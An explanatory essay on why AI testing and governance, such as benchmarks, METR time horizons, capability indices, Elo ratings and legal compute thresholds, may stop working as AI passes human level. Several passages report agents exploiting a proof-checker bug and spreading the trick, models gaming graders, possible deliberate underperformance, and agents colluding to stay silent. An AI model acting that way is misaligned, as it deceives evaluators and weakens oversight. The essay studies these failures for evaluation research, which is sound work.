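# Evaluation, institutions and coordination that must keep working after AGI

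## What changes when AI passes human level

Governments, AI companies and independent researchers oversee artificial intelligence (AI) by testing what new systems can do, asking experts to check the systems' work, letting outside assessors in, passing laws that apply once a system exceeds a measured size, and negotiating over how fast development should go. Most of this depends on people being able to score a system, judge its output, set a threshold that stays valid and respond in time. That is reasonable to expect while the systems are weaker than the people overseeing them, but it may not be if AI keeps improving past human level. Some of these methods would be weakened much more than others.

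### AGI and ASI

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. That bar is modest in one respect, since the median person is not an expert. But current models already outperform people at many tasks while failing at others, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

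Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts in virtually all domains. A program that is superhuman at only one thing, such as the Go-playing system AlphaGo, does not qualify. Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than that group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because, with unlimited technology, they could always match an ASI by building one and giving it the problem.

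A system that matches human experts in every field but doesn't exceed them falls between AGI and ASI. This range matters because a test or a judge can fail as soon as a system surpasses the particular people who wrote the test or do the judging, which may happen long before ASI.

Behind these informal definitions stands a formal one, the Legg-Hutter score, which measures intelligence as average performance over every task a computer could in principle pose:

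Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment with its own rewards, V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can compute the score, but Genewein and colleagues find it useful because it describes a continuum, with a theoretical maximum far above any real machine and no special point at the human level.

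Politicians use the words differently. In September 2026, US President Donald Trump urged the United Nations General Assembly to call frontier AI, the most capable systems in existence, "super intelligence". The label covers products already in use, none of which is an ASI in the sense above. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts the label among the broken metaphors that misdirect public concern.

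### Four pathways

Scaling, which means using larger models, more data and more computation, has driven most of the recent progress. It is also the only pathway with a track record to extrapolate from. Performance has often improved along approximate power laws as these inputs grew. But high-quality human text may run out later this decade, and it is unclear how far model-generated data can replace it.

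A paradigm shift would change how AI systems are built. Today's systems are large neural networks that learn mainly by predicting human-made data, go through further training, and stop learning once they are in use. A different architecture or training procedure might need far less data or energy. Genewein and colleagues admit that such a shift is nearly impossible to forecast, but they do not think this is a reason to ignore the possibility.

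Groups of AGI agents might also achieve what no member could alone, much as a research institute solves problems too hard for any single scientist. An operator can copy an agent together with everything it has learned, which is impossible with a person. An AGI chief executive could also talk to more or less every employee, which removes some of the need for layers of management. It is less certain what such a group would gain from being large. Human organisations benefit from parallel work and from the diversity of their members, but a thousand copies of one model may provide only the parallel work.

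In recursive improvement, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. It can do this through better code and chip designs, which Genewein and colleagues liken to genetic evolution, or through useful products such as proofs, tools and training data, which later systems inherit roughly as people inherit a culture. Agents can also specialise, which frees resources that the group can spend on growing and specialising again. The outcome could be explosive growth, an early fizzle or anything in between, and forecasters have no precedent on which to base a model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that developers "might soon" be able to build a system smart enough to develop its own successor. That is a conjecture, and Clark has a stake in the matter, though he is also close to the work.

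The pathways are not mutually exclusive, and progress on one can advance the others. Genewein and colleagues therefore doubt the common view that the arrival of AGI would bring a single upheaval. If AI kept improving afterwards, it would cause breakthroughs in one field after another, and society would face a series of transformations. Governments would have to keep revising their rules after AGI arrives.

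### Growth in effective compute

How quickly the series might unfold depends in large part on effective compute, the amount of computation available multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency (how little computation a given level of performance requires). Genewein and colleagues build their estimate from three yearly growth factors. Hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, investment in computation grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient:

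1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this to 10 times a year. The figure is rough because AI companies do not publish exact numbers for algorithmic efficiency, so outsiders have to estimate it indirectly. Any of the rates may also change, and small errors compound. If algorithms improved by a factor of 2 a year instead of 3, the product would be 7.5, and five years of growth would multiply effective compute by about 24,000 instead of 100,000. Both numbers are enormous, but ten times the effective compute does not make a system ten times as able, and nobody has a reliable rule for converting compute into capability.

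Research tends to get harder as a field matures. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes many years. If AI systems could do the work, Genewein and colleagues estimate, a company could run 18 times as many of them within hours by moving its computers off other jobs, or wait a little over a year for growth in effective compute to provide them at the same cost. The one-year estimate is somewhat generous, as they partly acknowledge, because some of that growth comes from spending more money. Without the increase in spending, effective compute grows 4.5 times a year and the wait is nearly two years, which is still very short compared with the decades over which the human workforce grew.

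### The assumption about alignment

All of this rests on the working assumption that researchers will solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, "to a sufficient degree", even after AGI. Genewein and colleagues stress that this is far from guaranteed. They assume it so that they can focus on technological trajectories, and they note that a failure of alignment could itself slow progress, because people can't make good use of an automated researcher they can't control.

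Assuming that AI systems will cooperate is a fair simplification in a forecast of capabilities, but it leaves out the hardest case for institutions. An evaluator has to allow for a system that behaves well only during tests, and a regulator has to allow for one that resists being switched off. People designing safeguards can therefore use the forecasts' estimates of speed, but they cannot assume that the systems will cooperate.

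### Plateaus and normal technology

AI might also stop improving. Money, energy or data could run short, or the present methods could reach their limit. The best argument for a halt specifically near human level is what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. Suppose a developer trained a modern model on as much text as today, but with no science from Newton onward. The model seems very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without the concepts of calculus or electromagnetism. If current models can only recombine concepts that people have already formed, they may get faster and more knowledgeable without going much beyond human thought. New concepts would then have to come from contact with the physical world, at the pace of physical experiments.

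They reply that progress would stop at exactly human level only if several bottlenecks proved insurmountable at once. With low confidence, they think it more likely that progress either stalls short of AGI or continues fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI, and they hold that the chance of reaching ASI within a decade or two is hard to dismiss. Even if individual models stalled, growth in computing would let companies run perhaps millions of copies within a few years, and large enough groups would probably be superhuman at least in quantity of work. The argument relies heavily on that last step, which depends on a question they list as open, namely which kinds of task a group of agents does better than its best member. A group should do well on work that splits into parallel parts, but may not on a problem that needs one new idea. Even a plateau at human level would not reassure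 institutions much, because a million workers of merely human ability would overwhelm any safeguard that has a person read everything they produce.

In "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. They dispute how soon this will change the world and whether it will take control away from humans. They call AI "normal" because they class it with electricity and the internet, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

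Their argument about speed distinguishes inventing a method from building products that use it, and both from the slow process of people changing how they work. Electric dynamos were in use for nearly 40 years before their effect appeared in productivity figures, because factories first had to rearrange their floors and retrain their staff. Similarly, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, yet it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Where mistakes can do serious harm, the need for safety slows adoption further. Self-driving cars took more than two decades of gradual trials on real roads. Recursive improvement, if it came, would not be "an exception to these patterns", according to a remark quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly. Narayanan was still making the broader case in October 2026, as a guest on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power*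 (2026).

The adoption figures are two years old and describe offices and factories in general. They are weaker evidence about AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research without waiting for customers to reorganise. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI development already relies heavily on AI, but they expect automation there to increase gradually, without a sudden take-off.

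Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more for control than intelligence does, and that the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. Because humans use tools, they say AI should be compared with people working with AI, and they see few real-world tasks in which AI alone would do far better. Chess is one such task, since a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the computer. They predict that forecasting elections and persuading people to act against their own interests will not be. If they are right, auditing, monitoring and automatic cut-offs of the kind engineers already use should keep AI under control without drastic new policy. Their disagreement with Genewein and colleagues is therefore largely about how many important tasks will turn out to be like chess. Checking a system's safety could be one of them, in which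 case human checkers would add little.

### Where systems stand in late 2026

Genewein and colleagues, who revised their report in November 2026, do not yet consider any system an AGI. They describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not general enough, with clear weaknesses in learning from experience after training, very long tasks and robust planning. Models are rapidly reaching the limits of demanding tests of expert knowledge, software engineering and advanced mathematics. The revised report cites an October 2026 preprint that lists Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as its author and presents a much faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. If the proof is sound, it overturns a conjecture on which many other results depend. There were also failures of control in 2026, in incidents that involved the AI platform Hugging Face among others, when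 groups of agents with a goal, an automated scorer and plenty of computation coordinated on approaches that nobody had intended.

### Six kinds of reliance

We can therefore ask whether each mechanism for testing or governing AI relies, as systems pass human level, on a human score, a human judge, a fixed number, time to react, a physical bottleneck or the consent of rivals.

A human score is the result people achieve on a task, or the time they take, used as a benchmark for AI. Once all systems exceed it, it can no longer be used to distinguish between them. Human judges have to understand the work and keep up with its volume. Their feedback is slow and expensive, which puts developers under pressure to do without it.

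Fixed legal thresholds become outdated as algorithms improve. Suppose a law applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then after three years a developer can match the performance of a model the law was meant to cover with one twenty-seventh of the computation, and the new model falls below the threshold. Governments will also have less time to react if a company can multiply its automated researchers in an afternoon, because a legislature needs months to hold a vote.

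Physical bottlenecks look more durable, because chips have to be made in factories, data centres need power, and many experiments take the same time however intelligent the experimenter is. But more efficient algorithms let the same chips do more, so a limit on hardware constrains AI less over time. A company or country that holds back alone may lose ground to rivals, and Genewein and colleagues call common international standards an "elusive, perhaps unrealistic" target. Many mechanisms rely on several of these conditions at once. For example, a treaty that caps the number of AI chips needs both the physical bottleneck and the consent of rivals, and it fails if either is lost.

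## Why tests based on human performance stop giving a reading

### How a benchmark saturates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an answer key or a grading program. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right, and developers often print the score of human experts beside it as a yardstick. Each score is only an estimate, because another set of questions of the same kind would have produced a slightly different result. If a model gets a share s of n questions right, the typical size of this chance variation, the standard error, is

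SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

Suppose one model answers 97 of 100 questions correctly and its successor answers all 100. The standard error of the difference is about 1.7 percentage points, and statisticians usually want a gap of roughly twice that, here 3.3 points, before they call a difference real. The gap is only 3 points and no model can score above 100, so nobody could use this test to show that any later model, however able, is better than the first one.

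A test can still be useful after models match human performance. If experts score 60% and the best models score between 70% and 85%, the test still ranks the models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves human scores out of its definition of saturation. It calls a benchmark saturated when scores no longer reliably distinguish the top models and those models are close to the test's ceiling.

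They looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks, ranging from knowledge quizzes to programming tasks. For each one they took the gap between the best and the fifth-best model, divided it by the standard error to get a ratio R, and calculated an index:

S = exp(−R²)

The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks to zero. A gap of one standard error gives 0.37, and half a standard error gives 0.78. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

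The count of 29 is less reliable than it looks. To stop a few huge tests from dominating, the calculation treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100, which makes the noise look larger. Using the full number of questions hardly changed the ranking of the benchmarks, but it moved 82% of them to a different one of the five classes. The index is also high when the leading models are clustered at a low score, a plateau that a better model could end.

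Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues give the reasoning test ARC-AGI as an example. But in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, according to *Claude Opus 5* by the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test.

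### FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch AI released the tier in July 2025, it had 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version in September and then solved the last problem still unsolved by any AI system. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, 14 months after its release.

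The corrections matter because faults in a test account for a larger share of the remaining errors as scores rise. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a flawless mathematician scores 95%, and an observer may mistake the missing 5% for room to improve. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, had a similar problem. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often failed had faulty checks, some of which rejected correct solutions.

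ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best frontier model at release scored 0.5%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra's results on 3 September depended on the harness, the software that feeds a model information, stores its notes and passes on its actions. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

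Changing the harness raised the score by 37 points, more than the 32-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on the standard harness. Someone ranking companies needs the standard figure, but a regulator who wants to know what the model could do for a determined user needs the higher one, and can never be sure that no better harness exists. At 99.9%, the test also can't distinguish a system that equals people from one that far exceeds them.

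### From human time to a time horizon

One way to avoid a ceiling of 100% is to measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, which has no upper limit. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced such a measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

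METR started with 170 software and research tasks that would take people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR then had skilled people attempt the tasks. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the method, explains that these testers earned extra for speed or success and had a limit of eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful testers' times, so one hour and four hours average to two. Because of the eight-hour limit, METR cannot have timed the longest tasks in full and has to estimate their length.

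It next ran each model about eight times on every task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, and fitted a logistic curve. This is an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. It can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. Suppose that b is 1 and h is 4 hours. The odds of success are then even for a 4-hour task, two to one for a 2-hour task, and four to one, or 80%, for a 1-hour task. The 80% horizon is therefore 1 hour, a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives both readings. A business would usually want more than 80% reliability, but the method cannot go much higher. If faulty grading makes 2% of the tasks impossible to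 pass, no model can succeed 99% of the time at any length.

The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019. It has grown faster since 2023, doubling every 131 days according to METR (2026). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

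Each doubling in the time a task takes humans need not make it harder for AI by the same amount. The statistician William Fithian tested this by fitting a flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so part of the past growth in horizons required relatively little improvement in AI. The human times are also doubtful, because METR timed few people, and Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers them a biased sample of METR's own peers.

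### Why the horizon lost precision in 2026

Fitting the curve requires some tasks that the model fails. If a model succeeds at nearly everything in the set, the data show that h is large but barely limit how large it could be. In January 2026, METR tried to keep the set hard enough by raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

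METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was 12 hours, but Lee pointed out that the confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling every four months, it would take about 15 months to get from one end of that range to the other. The estimate was therefore too imprecise to show whether progress had sped up since the last model. In May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, and METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with this set of tasks. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* relays METR's caution that measurements at that level are noisy.

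The same thing happened with a separate set of 37 benchmarks, which contain much shorter tasks that models must solve without first writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra was again too good for most of the set. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* places the model's 50% horizon anywhere between 8 minutes and 1 hour. The model scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the post notes that the S-shaped curve fits such results less well.

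METR responded in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure. METR estimates that the added tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The models did poorly at work that calls for judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

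These tasks can still separate strong models from weak ones, so the update restores some range. It relies partly on METR's researchers to judge whether a piece of work is useful, which takes more of their time than an automatic check and will work only while they can recognise good work.

Results from real workplaces suggest that the horizon overstates what systems can do outside a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's work is therefore a few hours at most, well below the 16 hours on METR's tasks. This comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the task lengths, and the models differ. Success also varied greatly with the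 kind of work, as agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from data like these that METR's chart is badly misleading and that the gap between real work and forecasts based on benchmarks is widening. He attributes the gap to selection, because a test that a computer can grade has to consist of clear-cut tasks. That is a good reason not to read "16 hours" as two days of an employee's work, but it does not show that progress is slow, since success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI nearly tripled in seven months. METR's horizon and OpenAI's figures could both be accurate, and a government that had only METR's horizon would expect office automation too early and learn little about how quickly AI research is changing.

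### What a human baseline would cost

Suppose that METR or a successor solved the problem of precision and kept adding longer tasks. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours that doubles every four months, three years bring nine doublings:

16 × 2⁹ = 8,192 hours

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so one person would need roughly four years to complete one task at the horizon. METR has used $150 an hour as the price of skilled work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, one attempt would cost about $1.2 million. Having three people attempt each of the 31 long tasks that METR's set contained after January 2026 would cost around $114 million, not counting anyone who gave up.

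An AI company or a government could pay that. The delay would be harder to accept, because at this pace the horizon would double another twelve times in the four years the testers needed to finish. Splitting each task among many people would be quicker, but it would measure how well a team coordinates, and the result would depend on how the organisers divided the work. The testers would also have to do without AI for four years, or the baseline would describe people working with an earlier model. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue that long, but even two more years at this pace would give a horizon of 1,024 hours, or about six months of work.

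METR can avoid the wait by estimating how long people would need. Its results then depend on estimates instead of measurements, and nobody can check the estimates for tasks that no person has ever done. METR has also tried to compare costs. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It then looked for the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder reports that the six models tested had values between $0 and $3,300, and METR considers the human cost very uncertain.

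The expenditure horizon measures the amount of improvement instead of recording only a pass or fail, and the contest already provides a record of human effort. But the horizon is defined as the budget at which people become better value than AI. Once AI is better value at every budget, no such point exists, and two systems of very different ability would both lack a finite horizon.

### The evaluation problem

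Saturation makes a strong system look weaker than it is, but optimisation can make a system look stronger. Developers train models to raise a score, and agents search for ways to satisfy a task's grader, so models can exploit any difference between what the grader checks and what its designers wanted. METR dropped or changed some tasks in January 2026 partly because models could easily get credit without doing the intended work.

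Genewein and colleagues call the combination of these difficulties the evaluation problem. To keep improving a general AI, developers need frequent, numerical feedback on its general ability. Systems eventually reach the top scores on fixed benchmarks, and once they exceed human level, people can no longer supply comparison answers or check results fast enough. Automated graders are fast, but their designers build them to assess the behaviour they anticipate. A strong system that fails with the usual approach will try others, including some that the grader cannot assess correctly.

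They illustrate this with a 2026 case study in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents quickly picked up the trick and used it to "solve" more open problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The case study suggests that the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to penalise cheats or call in the experimenters. The protest is encouraging, but an institution could not count on agents to object unless it had reason to trust them, and agents might also collude or persuade one another to stay silent.

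Genewein and colleagues treat the evaluation problem mainly as something that could slow AI down, since developers cannot improve what they cannot measure. It may affect regulators sooner. A developer needs only a rough signal of whether a model is improving, and can get one from a proof checker or from sales. A regulator has to know what a system can do in absolute terms, including things that nobody trained it to do. AI could therefore keep advancing for some time after outsiders can no longer tell how capable it is.

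### Tests of narrow dangerous abilities

Safety testing may not need a general measure of intelligence. An evaluator might only want to know whether a model can break into a well-defended computer network or help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. Companies attach extra safeguards to specific levels of dangerous abilities like these. A test for such a level only has to show whether a model has reached it. It doesn't have to rank the best models, so it still works if every later model gets full marks. Akhtar and colleagues write that when a benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined ability, scores near the ceiling may mean that models have mastered the task.

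This reply works best for abilities that people already have. Experts know what a successful break-in looks like, and they can check one without being as skilled as the system that carried it out. The threshold also stays fixed while the most advanced AI systems keep improving. Long after general benchmarks have saturated, narrow tests can still give a first warning that a model has become dangerous in a particular way.

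These tests are less dependable when a model fails them. A pass on a well-built test demonstrates an ability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators used a poor harness or gave the model too little time. If a rule had set its threshold at 80% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would have scored both above and below it on the same day. A model might also underperform deliberately. And because a realistic trial of a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous, evaluators often use safer substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory work. Models may score near the maximum on the substitute before they can do the work itself, and the company can then neither confirm the danger nor rule it out.

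Once every new model passes the threshold, the test also doesn't show how far above it each one is. Safeguards adequate for a system slightly better than a human hacker may fail against one that finds in an hour vulnerabilities that a large team would miss in a year. Evaluators would need a second, higher threshold and tasks hard enough to test for it. For abilities that no human expert has, they would have to write those tasks without knowing what success looks like.

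## Capability tests that need no human score

Genewein and colleagues see two ways to keep testing AI once people can no longer supply answers to compare against. Developers could automate the writing of tests, so that tests get harder as quickly as systems improve. Or they could set an open-ended goal, such as scientific progress, and measure how far each system gets. Both approaches still need a source of difficulty and a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones, and existing proposals provide these in very different ways.

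### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Evaluators could simply replace each benchmark when it saturates. But the record then breaks off, because a model from 2020 and one from 2026 have no informative test in common. The old model fails everything on a hard test, and the new one gets full marks on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, repair the record by placing every model and every benchmark on a single scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

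score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and had a computer find the values of C, D and α that fit them best. The calculation used no dates, no figures for computing power and no human results.

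Adding the same amount to every capability C and every difficulty D changes none of the predictions, so the scale has no natural zero. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 a year.

All this depends on different models having taken some of the same tests. If one group of models had taken only test A and another group only test B, nobody could tell whether higher scores in the second group came from better models or an easier test. Ho and colleagues therefore left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

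Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results come in. It set the scale, which has no maximum, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, while models without such reasoning have gained about 6 points a year.

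A scale without a maximum still needs tests that the best models have not saturated. If s is the score, the formula can be turned round to give

C = D + (1/α) × ln(s / (1 − s))

A small error in s then causes an error in C that is 1/(α × s(1 − s)) times as large. Since s(1 − s) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.02 at 98%, the same error in s causes an error in C roughly 13 times as large at 98% as at 50%. Chance variation in scores is smaller near the top, which reduces the factor to about 3.6. At 100% the logarithm is infinite. The fitting procedure penalizes extreme values, so it would still return a number for a model with full marks on everything, but that number would depend more on the strength of the penalty than on the model's ability.

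The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified version of the ECI to estimate one value at 161.6, give or take 0.75 points. When a hypothetical score of 95% raises the estimate to 176, the margin of error grows to 4 points, which is more than three months' progress at the recent rate.

New and harder tests restore the precision, though not immediately. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because so few models do well on them. A reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* objected that the index leaves out models from before 2023, so there is no way to tell how well it will work once all the current tests have saturated. The method needs no human score, but people or machines have to keep writing questions that the best model can't answer, and they have to know the answers themselves.

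A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found a second dimension that he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, so it publishes a separate index for cybersecurity.

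### Competition between systems

When two systems play against each other, the difficulty rises as the opponents improve. Chess federations rate players with a formula devised by the physicist Arpad Elo:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings of players A and B, and E is the score that A should expect per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. If A's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is −1 and

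E = 1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91

After each game, a player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual result, E is the expected result and K is a fixed step. If K is 20, a favourite 400 points ahead gains about 2 points for a win and loses about 18 for a defeat. The curve for E has the same S shape as the one Ho and colleagues use, with an opponent in place of a benchmark.

Chess programmers still rate their engines this way, long after the engines surpassed every human player. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, uses Elo ratings for long office-work assignments. It rates GPT-6 Astra about 90 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, which by the Elo formula means Astra should win about 63% of their comparisons. The rules of chess determine who wins a game, but a person or another model has to judge which of two business reports is better, so a rating for office work is only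 as reliable as that judge.

Elo ratings have no upper limit, but they measure only differences between systems, so no rating would change if every system improved equally. Organisers can keep old systems in the pool as fixed points. But an old system rated 1,200 points below its opponent scores only about one point in 1,000 games, so organisers also need intermediate opponents to measure the gap, just as Epoch AI needs overlapping benchmarks. A game also can't distinguish between systems that play it perfectly. Two perfect chess players would always finish a match level, however much their other abilities differed.

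Skill at such games may be weak evidence of how well a system works with others. In a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other's loss, so a player never has a reason to share information or accept a compromise that benefits both sides. A system could become unbeatable without having to do either. Most organisations depend on this kind of cooperation, and so does the safe use of AI alongside people. Genewein and colleagues leave open what a superhuman test of cooperation would look like. Team games are an obvious candidate, but their results depend on the partner as well as the system.

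A high rating does not show that a system is general, since AlphaGo mastered Go and nothing else. Organisers could average ratings over hundreds of games, but the average would depend on which games they picked. A single rating may not even describe skill at one game, because player A may usually beat B, B usually beat C, and C usually beat A.

### Tests written by AI

In a setter-solver scheme, one AI system (the setter) writes tasks and others try to solve them. The setter then replaces the tasks that were too easy or too hard. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the setter could search for the smallest set of tests that best tells systems apart. A task is most informative for this purpose when half of the systems pass it, and uninformative when all of them pass or all of them fail. Ten ideal pass-or-fail tasks could in principle distinguish 1,024 systems, because there are 2¹⁰ possible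 patterns of results. The output is a ranking, or a set of pass rates that evaluators could feed into a scale like the ECI.

The scheme has no fixed ceiling, since the tasks can keep getting harder as long as the setter can write them. But the setter has to know which answers are right, even for tasks it may be unable to solve. Some problems allow this. For example, a setter can multiply two large prime numbers in a fraction of a second and ask for the factors, which might take the solver years to find. It can also ask for a formal proof, which a computer can check.

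Problems of this kind are hard to solve and easy to mark, but they cover only a small part of what people want from AI. Testing a system on factoring doesn't measure whether it gives sound advice. A setter whose only aim is to separate models may also choose problems that do so perfectly but reveal nothing of interest about them, such as a type of word puzzle that one company's models fail because of how they process text.

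Avoiding this takes judgement about which abilities matter, and METR's staff saw no use in the evaluations that AI models designed for them in 2026. Better models may well design better tests, but the staff would eventually find those tests as hard to judge as any other superhuman work. They would have to decide whether a test measures what it should when they could not have written it and perhaps cannot follow it.

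### Compression

Kolmogorov complexity is a mathematical measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on people. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence, the quantity K in the Legg-Hutter score, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A line of code can print a million alternating zeros and ones. A slightly longer program can print the first million digits of π, although ordinary statistical tests and file-compression software such as ZIP detect no pattern in them. A program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to be about as long as the full list. To compress a sequence well, a system has to find the rule behind it, and that rule also predicts how the sequence continues.

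*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) presents a test built on this idea. A system receives sequences of increasing complexity and has to predict the next digits, or write a formula or program that reproduces the whole sequence. The results include the share of correct predictions and the length of the programs after compression. Because the standard is mathematical, the test works even if people do badly at these tasks.

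In one experiment, three AI forecasting models had to predict the last digit of sequences of zeros and ones. On sequences with a simple hidden rule, Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached 50%, no better than guessing. On random sequences, all three did about as well as chance, as expected.

In another experiment, language models were allowed to write any formula that produced a given sequence. As the sequences became more complex, the formulas grew longer and less orderly, until the models were in effect just copying out the sequence.

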